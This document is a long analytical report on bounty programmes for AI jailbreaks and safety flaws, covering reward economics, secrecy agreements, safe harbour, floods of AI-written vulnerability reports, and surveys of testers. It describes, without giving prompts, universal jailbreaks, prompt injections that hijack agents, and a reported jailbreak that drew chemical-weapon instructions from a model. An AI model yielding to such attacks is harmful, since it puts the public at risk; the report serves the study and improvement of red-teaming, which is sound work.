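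Anthropic's page *Public Vulnerability Reporting* has a form where people outside the private programme can submit universal jailbreaks related to biological threats, but the page mentions no reward. In 2026, Anthropic also opened a channel on HackerOne for jailbreaks that get its model Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both red team AI models, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that this channel is unpaid but requires no non-disclosure agreement. Gleave also runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

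Google began rewarding reports of AI flaws in 2023, and *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a dedicated programme for them in October 2025. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported that the programme's managers admitted the earlier scope "wasn't always clear". SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems as out of scope. However, the Forum post says that Google does pay when a prompt injection makes a product take a harmful action. The tester therefore has to demonstrate the harmful action as well as the injection.

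Mozilla, the non-profit-backed maker of the Firefox browser, runs 0DIN, which buys reports of flaws in other companies' models. 0DIN notifies the affected developer and eventually publishes the flaw. It also sells what it learns to corporate customers as testing tools and data. The advertised maximum is $15,000, but in June 2026 0DIN's *Program Scope* listed most jailbreaks at $500 to $1,000 and excluded those that only got Claude models to discuss illicit substances.

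### What a tester can expect to earn

A high maximum reward attracts attention, but a tester who finds a flaw may still earn nothing. The expected payoff depends on four chances as well as the reward:

expected payoff = reward × chance of finding a flaw × chance that the model is still in scope × chance of acceptance × chance of being first

A tester might spend 20 hours on an attack that would pay $2,000. If the four chances are 30, 80, 50 and 50 per cent, the overall chance of payment is 6 per cent, and the expected payoff is $120, or $6 an hour. Doubling the reward would raise this to $12 an hour. Clearer rules that let the tester avoid ineligible flaws and be certain of acceptance would have the same effect without changing the advertised reward.

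Testers may find it hard to predict whether OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty will accept a report. The detailed rules quoted in the Forum post allow prompt injections that work less than half the time if their impact is high and the tester proves they are not flukes. The post's author considers the 50 per cent standard far too strict. An attack that works one time in ten could hijack about 100 agents if 1,000 of them read the same page. But the tester has to run that attack about 50 times to see five successes, and OpenAI may still decide that the impact is too low.

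The biology bounties are closer to all-or-nothing prizes. A tester who spends 26 hours on OpenAI's $50,000 prize would need about a 1 per cent chance of winning to match the $20 an hour that testers averaged in Anthropic's 2024 classifier bounty. Before OpenAI doubled the prize, the tester would have needed about a 2 per cent chance.

Nobody in Anthropic's bounty achieved a complete universal jailbreak, so even a 1 per cent chance of winning OpenAI's prize may be an optimistic estimate, although OpenAI's safeguards are different. Awards for partial success could keep some testers participating even though almost all of them would miss the full prize, as such awards may have done at DEF CON. But OpenAI grants these awards at its own discretion, so testers can't easily count on them.

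The rules on duplicate reports also affect testers' risk. In its security bounty, Anthropic pays only the first person who reports a flaw. 0DIN splits the reward among reports that arrive within seven days of the first if the flaw is of medium or higher severity. If two testers submit equally good reports of a $2,500 flaw in the same week, each gets $1,250. Under a first-report rule, each would have the same expected payoff but an even chance of getting nothing. For minor flaws, 0DIN pays the first reporter the full reward, the second reporter half of it and the third a fifth, so duplicates cost testers less and 0DIN more.

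0DIN further reduces wasted work by inviting testers to send a short summary first. Within three business days, it tells them whether the flaw is in scope and roughly how much it might pay. Testers still have to find the flaw before they get this answer, but they can then decide whether a full report is worth writing.

### When a new model arrives

When OpenAI's biology bounty stopped covering GPT-5.5, a tester who had spent 20 hours on an attack against that model could only hope it would also work on GPT-5.6. 0DIN's terms also require a flaw to affect the latest available generation of a model. These rules make sense for a company that wants to protect its current products, but they put most of the burden of a model change on testers with unfinished work.

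A new model also brings new flaws and lets latecomers compete on more equal terms. Some testers may return for the release, while others may quit because they are tired of starting again. Overall participation could rise or fall, and an increase in reports after a release could hide the loss of experienced testers.

Severity ratings can also disadvantage testers who do slow, difficult work. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks adds up scores for four things: how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero on the last. That score is reasonable as a measure of immediate danger, and the channel pays nothing. But a company that used the same scale to set rewards could pay less for a finding because it had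 taken longer.

### Secrecy

Both biology bounties require an NDA. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". A tester who signs may therefore be unable to use their best work to build a reputation, which some people value more than the money.

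The agreements also leave it unclear whether testers may report a jailbreak to a second developer whose model has the same weakness. This prevents the second developer from free riding on the first one's bounty but leaves the second developer's users exposed. For ordinary security flaws, by contrast, Anthropic promises never to restrict reports to other organisations.

Some secrecy is justified because a working method for extracting weapons instructions is dangerous until the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and propose that testers keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential but be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set waiting period. They would also allow testers to report to governments and other affected developers.

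Their evidence that secrecy drives testers away is thin. It includes critical comments on the forum Hacker News, where one person interested in the work called signing an NDA "a lot to ask". Comments like this can show why someone might stay away, but not how many people stay away for that reason.

Testers outside a private programme may have nowhere useful to send a jailbreak. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that its model had given instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from acknowledging such reports, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. They do not show that this happened at xAI, and understaffing would also explain the lack of a personal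 reply.

### Account bans and legal protection

Red teamers try to produce outputs that developers' usage policies forbid, so a tester without explicit permission could lose their account. They take this risk even if they find nothing and earn no reward. If each session carries a 1 per cent risk of a ban, a tester who does 50 sessions has about a 39 per cent chance of losing the account. For someone who values the account at $500, that is an expected loss of about $200, in addition to the time spent testing.

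*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes two voluntary commitments to reduce these risks. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith, in the public interest and according to established disclosure practices. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their research from account termination. Testers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue them could still cut off their access to the model.

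The proposal's most important condition is that a company must not be the only judge of who acted in good faith, because it could then withdraw protection from a tester whose findings were embarrassing. The paper criticised Anthropic and Meta for reserving this power. Anthropic's security policy of May 2026 still leaves good faith to the company's "sole determination". The policy promises not to take legal action but does not mention keeping accounts open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that such protections may not clearly apply to jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from security programmes.

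An attacker could falsely claim to be a researcher, but a company can reduce this risk by asking testers to identify themselves in advance. Anthropic already asks participants in its security bounty to create accounts with a HackerOne email address and to label their requests. It could extend that system to model testing and have a person review a labelled account before suspending it. This would not protect testers who want to remain anonymous.

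### Six rewards in OpenAI's safety bounty

According to the Forum post, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded six flaws, with an average payout of $250 over the previous three months. These figures exclude OpenAI's biology and security bounties. The post was online by early June 2026. It gives July 2025 as the programme's start date, but OpenAI announced the programme on 25 March 2026.

The monthly rate depends on the starting date. Six rewards in the ten weeks after the announcement would be about 2.6 a month, not far below the four valid reports a month that Sridhar and Ng found at a typical HackerOne programme. Six since July 2025 would be about one every two months. OpenAI's security bounty rewarded 409 flaws between April 2023 and the launch of the safety programme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. That is about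 12 a month, much higher than either estimate.

Another report suggests that OpenAI may have started paying rewards before it announced the programme. A few days after the launch, the technology news outlet DIGIT found that Bugcrowd, which hosts the bounty, showed two rewards averaging $500. If OpenAI had paid both after 25 March, they would still have counted towards a three-month average in early June, and that average would have been above $250, because $250 is the minimum reward. Alternatively, Bugcrowd may calculate its averages in some other way.

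The post gives three possible explanations for the low count: OpenAI's systems may already be robust, too few people may know about the bounty, or OpenAI may be accepting as little as possible to save money. Its author thinks the first is the most likely.

That explanation may be only partly right, because participants in Gray Swan's second competition broke every model, though often with attacks that did not work reliably. Agents could therefore have many weaknesses but only a few that meet the 50 per cent standard. It would then be correct to call the systems robust and also to call the acceptance criteria narrow, and the count would depend on where OpenAI set the threshold.

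OpenAI and Google give reasons other than cost for the narrow scope of their bounties. OpenAI describes disallowed content as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes", according to the Forum post. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. This dispute is about jailbreaks and does not explain why OpenAI has rewarded so few flaws in agents, which its programme covers.

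No public evidence settles whether too few people are looking. The author suggests a notice about the bounty inside the chatbot as a remedy, and this would also be an inexpensive test. If OpenAI showed the notice to a random half of users and that half sent in many more valid reports, lack of awareness would be one reason more people don't take part.

### Open or invitation-only

Anthropic said it limited its 2025 campaign to invited testers so that it could give them timely feedback. This may help retention, since newcomers to Wikipedia found unexplained rejection discouraging. However, the limit also excludes people from the start, and dropout rates don't count them.

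Google's figures suggest that a small invited group can be very productive. *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that an invitation-only AI event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, or roughly $5,700 a report. By October, Google's rewards for AI flaws since 2023 had reached just over $430,000. If that total includes Tokyo, reports from outside the event earned only about $30,000 in two years. However, Google may have counted the event separately, and the invited experts would probably have found some of the same flaws without it. The comparison covers only money, so it can't show whether the open programme found a wider range of problems.

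The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute think that more open bounties for AI safeguards bring in varied reports, while invitation-only ones are easier to control (Parsons, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*). They suggest that a hybrid might combine these advantages by letting anyone take part and giving trusted testers extra access. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they also warn that managing the reports could take a lot of work. They advise developers to fix known weaknesses before opening a programme.

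Parsons, an executive at the bounty platform Intigriti, says that private programmes are more likely to attract people with scarce AI security skills, but that many people acquire those skills in public programmes. This creates another opportunity for free riding, because a company that opens its bounty to beginners pays to review their weak reports, while its rivals can later invite the ones who become good. If every company waits for the others to do the training, the supply of testers may shrink even though all the companies want to hire.

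An entry test would be one compromise. The Forum post proposes a practice environment without sensitive information, where applicants who lack a track record could show how they attack a model and revise their approach. A company could admit people based on the quality of those attempts, which might let in a capable student whom a form asking about affiliation and experience would exclude.

### The missing figures

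The counts that companies publish can't show whether participation is falling. Google paid over 700 researchers in 2025, but that figure covers all its bounties, most of which have nothing to do with AI. 0DIN's leaderboard lists 157 submissions for its most prolific contributor and 43 for the fifth most prolific, but it lacks the dates needed to measure decay and the total for all contributors needed to measure concentration.

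The most useful figures for an open bounty would be how many people make at least one attempt each month, how many of them also made one the month before, and how many reports reviewers reject for each reason. These figures would help distinguish between the three explanations for OpenAI's six rewards. Few attempts would suggest too few testers, many attempts but few reports would suggest robust systems, and many reports closed as out of scope would suggest narrow acceptance criteria.

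Private programmes would also need to publish how many people apply and how many they admit. Without application numbers, outsiders can't tell whether a drop from 50 active testers to 30 comes from a lack of interest or stricter selection.

OpenAI already has the data to calculate a return rate. It let everyone who had applied to the GPT-5.5 biology bounty continue without reapplying, so it can count how many of those who attacked GPT-5.5 went on to attack GPT-5.6. Anthropic could do the same for the testers it carried over from its 2024 bounty to the 2025 campaign and then to the continuing programme. Both companies could publish these rates without revealing testers' names or jailbreaks.

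An independent body could collect such figures from all developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house that would receive jailbreak reports, grade them, pass them to every affected company and publish statistics on their frequency, severity and time to repair. To detect participation decay, it would also have to ask developers how many people had searched and found nothing. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities took an early step towards such a clearing house by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool for sending reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, which has coordinated software disclosures since 1988.

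## Machine-written reports and the limits of reviewers

A bounty can also fail because it receives more reports than its reviewers can check. In 2025 and 2026, AI tools made it easy to produce a detailed report of a software flaw, and some organisations responded by ending rewards or closing programmes. The curl project and Google both explained publicly why they did so. Their cases concern ordinary software, so they show how excessive reports affect reviewers but not how common the problem is in AI testing.

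### curl ends its rewards

curl is a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. The project began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019. Daniel Stenberg, who founded it and still leads its development, described how the team reviews reports in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). At that time, seven maintainers were receiving three or four reports a week. Assessing one took anything from hours to several days and usually involved several people. Only a small fraction of the reports described real vulnerabilities.

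Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that payments would stop on 31 January. A project document quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* blames the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The maintainers did not object to AI itself. Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to a Swedish news story quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

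At first the decision seemed to work. Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that by late February the flow of reports had "dried out substantially". But the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and he wasn't sure how much of the drop came from the move. GitHub lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

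Reports then came in faster than ever, and most were good. About 15 to 16 per cent described confirmed vulnerabilities, according to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos*. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that by late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. On one Thursday that month, 18 reports arrived within 24 hours, as many as curl had received in two months two years earlier, according to his weekly email of 18 May.

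In *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg next announced that the maintainers would handle no vulnerability reports in July, except for customers with paid support contracts. The break gave them some rest but did not reduce the flow of reports for long. In September, Stenberg cleared the queue and wrote up thirteen confirmed flaws, and then "the next wave hit" (Stenberg's email, 13 September). In October, about ten new reports a day arrived over a weekend and the following days (Stenberg's email, 24 October).

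Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public on GitHub. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) explains that this doesn't reduce the work each report takes but may spread it among more people. *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) describes how anyone can comment on whether an issue is a real vulnerability before the maintainers decide. Reports of the most serious flaws remain private because attackers can also read public discussions.

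Ending payments therefore didn't end the overload. It may have reduced the number of invented reports, which Stenberg says in *ignore the slop* (2026) have practically disappeared since the spring. However, people from many other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and git, reported the same trend in an informal poll described in *High-Quality Chaos*. curl's decision to stop paying can't explain an improvement elsewhere, so better AI tools probably account for much of it.

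### Google closes part of a programme

Google has kept paying for reports and has had more trouble with bad ones. Its bounty for the open-source software it publishes began in August 2022 and offered between $100 and $31,337 for a flaw (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). In March 2026, Google described a "massive surge in AI-generated reports" (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some reports contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding mistakes that had little effect on security, such as mistakes in code that never runs.

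Google responded by dropping some smaller rewards and asking for better proof. For certain categories, according to CSO Online (2026), a researcher had to either reproduce the flaw in OSS-Fuzz or supply a fix that the project had already accepted. OSS-Fuzz is a service that automatically feeds programs unusual inputs to expose faults.

Seven months later, Google closed the main part of the programme because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It has accepted no new reports of product vulnerabilities there since 1 October. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google will rework the programme and give an update in the first quarter of 2027. Google still accepts reports about its software supply chain, meaning the systems that build and distribute the code. It has directed other researchers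 to its remaining bounties, including the one for AI products, and to a scheme that pays for security improvements.

Other companies have also suspended bounties because of AI-written reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

The contrast between curl and Google fits the idea that money attracts careless reports, but it is weak evidence. Google published no counts, and its programme covered many varied projects. The two organisations may also use different criteria for what counts as a valid report.

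### Who pays for a bad report

Sending careless reports can be profitable even if almost none of them earn a reward. The security company Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 submissions to its public bounty since 2017, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. The rewards came to $599,695, or about $447 per paid report. Suppose someone uses AI to produce reports for $1 each, and only one in a hundred earns $447. The sender would earn an average of $4.47 per report, for a profit of $3.47. If each report takes half an hour to review, reviewers would spend 50 hours to find one valid flaw.

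The sender ignores those 50 hours because someone else works them. Any sender can use reviewers' time, but an hour spent on one report cannot be spent on another. The problem is therefore overuse of a shared resource, whereas free riding means holding back effort that would benefit everyone. An organiser who recruits more participants to overcome free riding could make overuse worse.

The review time needed per valid report can grow quickly. Suppose a programme receives 100 reports a month, of which 15 are valid, and each report takes 30 minutes to review. Reviewers spend 50 hours, or 3.3 hours per valid report. If AI tools raise the total to 500 reports, of which 25 are valid, reviewers need 250 hours, or 10 hours per valid report. The extra 400 reports contain only ten valid ones, so reviewers spend 20 hours for each additional valid report.

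If reviewers have only 60 hours a month, they can read 120 reports. That was enough to read all 100 of the original reports, including the 15 valid ones. If they now read 120 of the 500 reports, chosen at random, they will find about six valid ones, so the organisation will learn of fewer flaws than before even though the public has found more.

Half an hour may also be too low an estimate. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive. A convincing fake can take much longer to dismiss. Sophos describes a submission so vivid that its engineers spent part of a weekend on a call trying to reproduce the problem before they discovered that the sender had made it all up.

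Overload could also cause participation decay. Honest testers whose reports wait behind hundreds of bad ones may get slower and less helpful replies, and on Wikipedia, unexplained rejection was associated with newcomers leaving. Neither curl nor Google has published figures that show whether this happened to their regular contributors.

### When the reports are real

A flood of AI-written reports can include many real vulnerabilities. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg's blog. He wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that the October release alone fixed 22. The maintainers rated one of them high in severity, the first since 2023, and brought the release forward by a few weeks because of it. Keverenge reports that PageBreak, an AI agent at Google, has found more than 500 flaws of a common type in the company's own web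 applications.

Whether a report counts as "valid" also depends on whether it must identify a vulnerability or just something to fix. In November, a free scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the maintainers judged 5 to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, 3 not to be bugs, and one to be completely wrong. So 11 per cent of the claims were correct, but 91 per cent of the reports identified something to fix. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for calling a minor flaw a vulnerability, which lowered the first figure. Google's "not valid" submissions may likewise include many real but harmless bugs.

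A real bug creates more work after the review. Once the curl team confirms a vulnerability, someone must write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory for users. AI-written reports often suggest a fix, but Stenberg found that people usually still had to analyse the problem and write their own fix. Thirteen days after the scanner's email, the team still had not dealt with 11 of the bugs.

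The table extends the earlier example by assuming that each valid report takes eight hours to fix and announce.

| Situation | Reports | Valid | Hours of review | Hours of fixing | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 100 | 15 | 50 | 120 | 170 |
| Many poor reports | 500 | 25 | 250 | 200 | 450 |
| Many good reports | 500 | 75 | 250 | 600 | 850 |

In the last row, review time per valid report is back to 3.3 hours, but the programme needs far more work than with the poor reports. A perfect filter would save 237.5 of the 250 review hours in the second row but only 212.5 in the third, where most of the work is fixing. curl seems to have moved from the second situation towards the third during 2026.

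Maintainers can't simply ignore minor flaws. Each confirmed vulnerability normally gets a number in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws. If curl refused to list a real one, the reporter could appeal and someone else could list it. Stenberg has instead become stricter about accepting flaws that depend on combinations of settings nobody is likely to use.

More people to fix bugs would help, and some reporters become fixers. According to Stenberg's email of 25 September, Aisle, a company that scans software with AI, reported 160 ordinary bugs to curl that month, many with fixes attached. One of its employees had become the fourth most frequent contributor of code to curl that year. Stenberg would also like the companies that rely on curl to pay for more developers, though he doubts many will.

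### Comparing the remedies

None of the remedies has good experimental evidence behind it, and each keeps out some people whose reports would be useful.

| Remedy | Evidence | Who may stay away |
|---|---|---|
| No cash | curl received fewer reports for about a month, then more than before | People who need the income |
| Required proof | Google asked for more proof in March and closed the main part of the programme in October | People who notice a flaw but can't program |
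| Reputation thresholds | No published results from curl or Google | Newcomers |
| Automated triage | Sophos recommends it but gives no results | People whose findings are hard to reproduce automatically |
| Entry deposits | No results from curl or Google | People with little money, and anonymous testers |

Ending cash rewards hurt curl less than it might hurt other projects. Companies with powerful AI tools now scan curl without the offer of a prize, and finding a flaw in such widely used software can still bring recognition. A less famous project might lose its skilled testers. When Google raised the rewards in its main bounty, reports of valuable bugs increased much more than reports overall, so the people who leave an unpaid programme may include those who find the most valuable bugs.

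Changing the rewards is a less drastic option. Google has cut some rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser to about a tenth of their former size but still pays up to $250,000 for a complete attack, according to SecurityWeek. It expects its total payouts in 2026 to exceed the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* describes the aim as encouraging reports with concrete proof and, ideally, a suggested fix. Lower rewards for simple flaws make mass submission less profitable, but they also give beginners less reason to start.

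Proof is now a weaker sign of effort. Writing a program that demonstrates a flaw used to be a difficult part of a reporter's work, but Stenberg says it now takes "a prompt or two". Proof is still valuable if reviewers can run it, because a fake will fail. Google's stricter rules may still have helped. They covered only certain categories, and the flood might have been worse without them.

Requiring a fix with each report can also leave reviewers with as much work, because they then have to check the proposed code changes. AI-assisted code changes submitted to curl rose steeply in the autumn, and Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand what they were submitting. The project now limits each person to two open proposals at a time.

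Such limits are gentler than a reputation threshold because newcomers can still send a first report. Most of the contributors Hata and colleagues studied had earned only one bounty, and a programme that required an earlier success would have turned them away before they earned it. However, people can easily evade individual limits with extra accounts, so curl would also like to be able to set a minimum account age. Bugcrowd, which hosts Sophos' bounty, permanently bans accounts that submit speculative reports in bulk.

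Automated triage could save the most time. Sophos suggests starting a clean copy of the product, replaying the attack and confirming or rejecting the claim before any person reads the report. This works best for flaws with an obvious result, such as a crash. The test might not reproduce a flaw that appears only in one customer's unusual setup, and a beginner whose report was rejected automatically would have nobody to ask about it.

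A refundable deposit, which the organiser keeps if it rejects the report, would make senders bear some of the cost of bad reports. In the Sophos example, a $5 deposit would turn the careless sender's expected profit of $3.47 into a loss of about $1.48. An honest tester whose reports succeed 19 per cent of the time, Sophos' average, would on average lose about $4 in deposits and earn about $85 in rewards per report. The organiser would have to refund deposits for honest mistakes and duplicates, or it would profit from rejecting good work. Even $5 may be a serious obstacle for someone in a poor country or without a bank card.

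### Reports of model misbehaviour

AI can write a report about a chatbot as easily as one about a web server, so people would have the same incentive to flood reviewers with chatbot reports. The rush of single jailbreaks that ended the $50 bounty at DEF CON in 2024 was a small example of such a flood. People at the event may have written most of these by hand, which suggests that rewarding easy findings can overload reviewers even without automation.

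Made-up reports should be easier to catch. If a tester claims that a model hosted by its developer gave a dangerous answer, the developer can look for the conversation in its own records. Because a model's answers vary randomly, the developer can also rerun the prompt a hundred times at little cost to measure how often the attack works. Both checks are harder when the tester used a downloaded copy of a model or an agent that depends on other companies' websites.

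Judging the seriousness of a real answer is harder to automate. Stenberg finds that both AI tools and people are bad at telling a bug from a vulnerability, and it may be even harder to tell an undesirable answer from a dangerous one. A reviewer may need to know biology to tell whether instructions for making a pathogen would work. An AI developer can afford more staff than curl can, but spending more won't quickly increase the number of people with that expertise.

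Identifying duplicates would also take more judgement. Two reports about the same line of faulty code clearly overlap, but two differently worded jailbreaks may exploit the same weakness or different ones. An AI tool could rewrite one successful prompt in hundreds of ways and submit each as a new finding. A developer could group prompts by whether the same defence blocks them, but only after building that defence.

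curl can ask the public to help assess minor flaws because they do limited harm before a fix is ready. A developer can't do the same with a working method for extracting weapons instructions. It would have to rely on a small group of vetted reviewers, however many reports arrived.

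## What testers say about joining and leaving

Slow answers from overloaded reviewers may drive testers away. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023), bug bounty hunters ranked poor responsiveness as their biggest problem. Surveys and interviews can uncover reasons that don't appear in a log of reports, but they mostly reach people who are still taking part.

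### How bug hunters rank their reasons

Akgul and colleagues ran three studies. In 2019, they recruited 56 hunters through social media, mailing lists and chat channels, and asked them to list what affected their choice of programme, their reasons for leaving one, and the benefits and problems of bounties in general. A second group of 159 hunters rated 54 factors drawn from those lists. Most of this group had probably answered a direct message that the researchers sent to 586 people with a public bug report from the first half of 2020. The researchers also interviewed 24 people from the two surveys.

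Instead of averaging the ratings, they estimated a "worth" for each factor from how often people rated it above others in the same category:

chance of ranking A above B = worth of A / (worth of A + worth of B)

Among the benefits of bounties, money had a worth of 0.191, learning 0.170, enjoyment 0.140 and reputation 0.048. Based on these values, a hunter would rank money above reputation about 80 per cent of the time, but above learning only 53 per cent.

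When hunters choose between programmes, scope matters most, ahead of the expected reward. Fifteen interviewees preferred a wide scope, mostly because it gives them more places to find bugs. Twelve preferred newer programmes, where they generally expected more bugs to remain. This fits the idea that new programmes draw hunters away from old ones. But six preferred older programmes, in some cases because the staff had more experience with reports. The interviewers discussed only some factors with each person, so these counts don't show how common each view is.

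The table lists some of the problems that hunters described.

| Problem | Hunters who listed it, out of 56 | Worth in the rating survey |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or missing replies | 30 | 0.130 |
| Disappointing decisions, such as a lowered severity | 26 | 0.120 |
| Unclear scope | 3 | 0.082 |
| Poor support from the platform | 1 | 0.079 |
| Duplicates | 4 | 0.078 |
| Stress and uncertainty | 5 | 0.062 |
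| Boredom | 8 | 0.050 |
| Managers who are difficult to work with | 23 | 0.044 |

Few hunters mentioned duplicates or unclear scope unprompted, but both ranked fairly high when the survey listed them. Some interviewees considered duplicates inevitable, which may be why few hunters brought them up. An organiser who asks only "what problems have you had?" could therefore miss problems that testers take for granted.

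A programme can lose findings to disputes even if no tester leaves. Sixteen interviewees recalled disagreeing with a programme's evaluation of a bug, and two said they might not report a possible bug if they expected an argument about scope. One hunter said they stopped testing a company's website after its automatic firewall kept blocking them.

The rankings don't show which problems make people leave, since a hunter can rank slow replies as the worst problem and still continue for years. In the first survey, the researchers asked directly what makes people leave, but they merged the answers with the general complaints before the rating survey because the two lists overlapped so much. The interviewers asked people whether they planned to continue, but none of the three studies tracked whether they did.

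The survey also showed that companies can free ride. Hunters ranked access to published bug reports third among 13 platform features, because they learn from other people's methods. But they ranked permission to publish only twelfth among 15 factors in choosing a programme. A company that forbids publication would therefore probably lose few hunters, and its testers could still learn from the reports other companies allow to be published. If every company did this, hunters would have little to learn from. AI bounties that require non-disclosure agreements bring the field closer to that.

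### Hunters who stay with one product

The survey by Hata and colleagues suggests that loyal hunters want something different from those who move around, but the team could find email addresses for only nine of the most active contributors. According to the paper's text, three of those who replied were loyal and four moved around, but the totals in its table imply the reverse.

Loyal hunters and those who moved around both mentioned bounties. Three loyal hunters also wanted to make the product secure and help its users, as did one hunter who moved around. Loyal hunters often used the product themselves or liked the organisation behind it, and nobody in the other group gave either reason. One loyal hunter wrote that feeling appreciated by the vendor mattered more than the bounty. Another wanted to hear information and stories from the vendor, not just exchange reports for money.

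The loyal hunters worked for several hours a week themselves and left their computers searching all the time. A bounty programme that measured effort by network traffic could therefore count hunters as active after they had lost interest, if their software was still running. The survey had five questions, none of them about whether people intended to continue.

### Why money can matter without changing much

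When Google raised its bounty rewards, the total number of bugs rose by a much smaller percentage than the average payment, and the clearest gains were in the most valuable bugs. So even if money is the main benefit of bounties, higher rewards may not bring in many more reports.

These findings are compatible because the survey measured how much money matters to hunters overall, while Google's change tested how they respond to larger bounties. A hunter might quit if the bounties disappeared but have no spare time to work more if they doubled.

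The interviews suggest another reason. Three hunters who specialised in severe bugs cared about large rewards for those bugs. Three others looked mainly at the payments for low- and medium-severity bugs because they thought they were unlikely to find critical ones. A higher maximum reward would appeal to the specialists but give the others little reason to change. Six interviews are too few to show how common either attitude is, but the answers fit the pattern at Google.

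People may also understate a motive. Reputation ranked ninth out of ten benefits, but hunters valued invitations to private programmes more than twice as highly as the platforms' reputation systems, and five interviewees said a good reputation helped them get such invitations. Hunters may therefore care about reputation points mainly because they can lead to invitations. If an organiser removed a leaderboard because of the low ranking, hunters might mind more than the organiser expected.

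### Why experts take AI red-teaming work

Much less survey evidence exists for AI testing. Singh and colleagues conducted interviews and observed three public events. The interviews they quote date from 2023, before testing shifted towards agents.

Learning was a motive here too. An academic who had tested models for several companies said she learned more from each one, building on what she already knew. But she did not depend on the income, and noted that the work is temporary and has no employment benefits. A human rights specialist used red teaming to gather evidence for her own assessments of technology companies. People like these may continue as long as testing helps their main work, even if the rewards change.

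Others take part because companies keep asking them. One researcher said that people in civil society, especially those who work on online gender-based violence, often end up testing these systems. If companies rely on the same few specialists, each new request adds to their workload, and general recruitment might not replace one who leaves.

Non-disclosure agreements can have the same effect as disputes over scope. Contracted red teamers often stayed but chose not to tell the company about a safety problem, in case they later wanted to speak about it publicly without breaking the agreement.

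Low pay can also reduce the value of testing without reducing the number of testers. One interviewee said of crowdworkers, "People just want to hurry up and get paid." Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote a template asking for an insulting term, then changed a few words each time. They completed more tasks this way but gave little thought to whether the attacks were useful.

Interviews like these show why a person might accept or refuse more work, but not how many people came back.

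### The strain of producing harmful answers

Red teamers often have to play someone malicious. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this makes the work different from content moderation, where people judge harmful material that already exists. A tester might have to write as a white supremacist would, get a racist answer from the model, record how harmful it is and start again.

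Their case rests largely on comparisons with other work. They cite a survey of 188 content moderators in which 93 per cent had moderate to severe distress. They also cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. Participants showed signs of stress even though they knew she was not real, but less when she communicated only by text. Much red teaming takes place in text, so this weaker effect is probably the better comparison.

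Evidence from testers is mixed. Pendse and colleagues cite earlier research in which red teamers reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, but also an Anthropic study in which testers felt positive about their tasks. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, a 2024 paper, notes that there is little empirical research on the psychological effects. None of this shows how many people stop testing because of distress.

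Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured distress directly in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who often face the prejudice that they are less able than people from prestigious universities in the capital. Each spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express this prejudice. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

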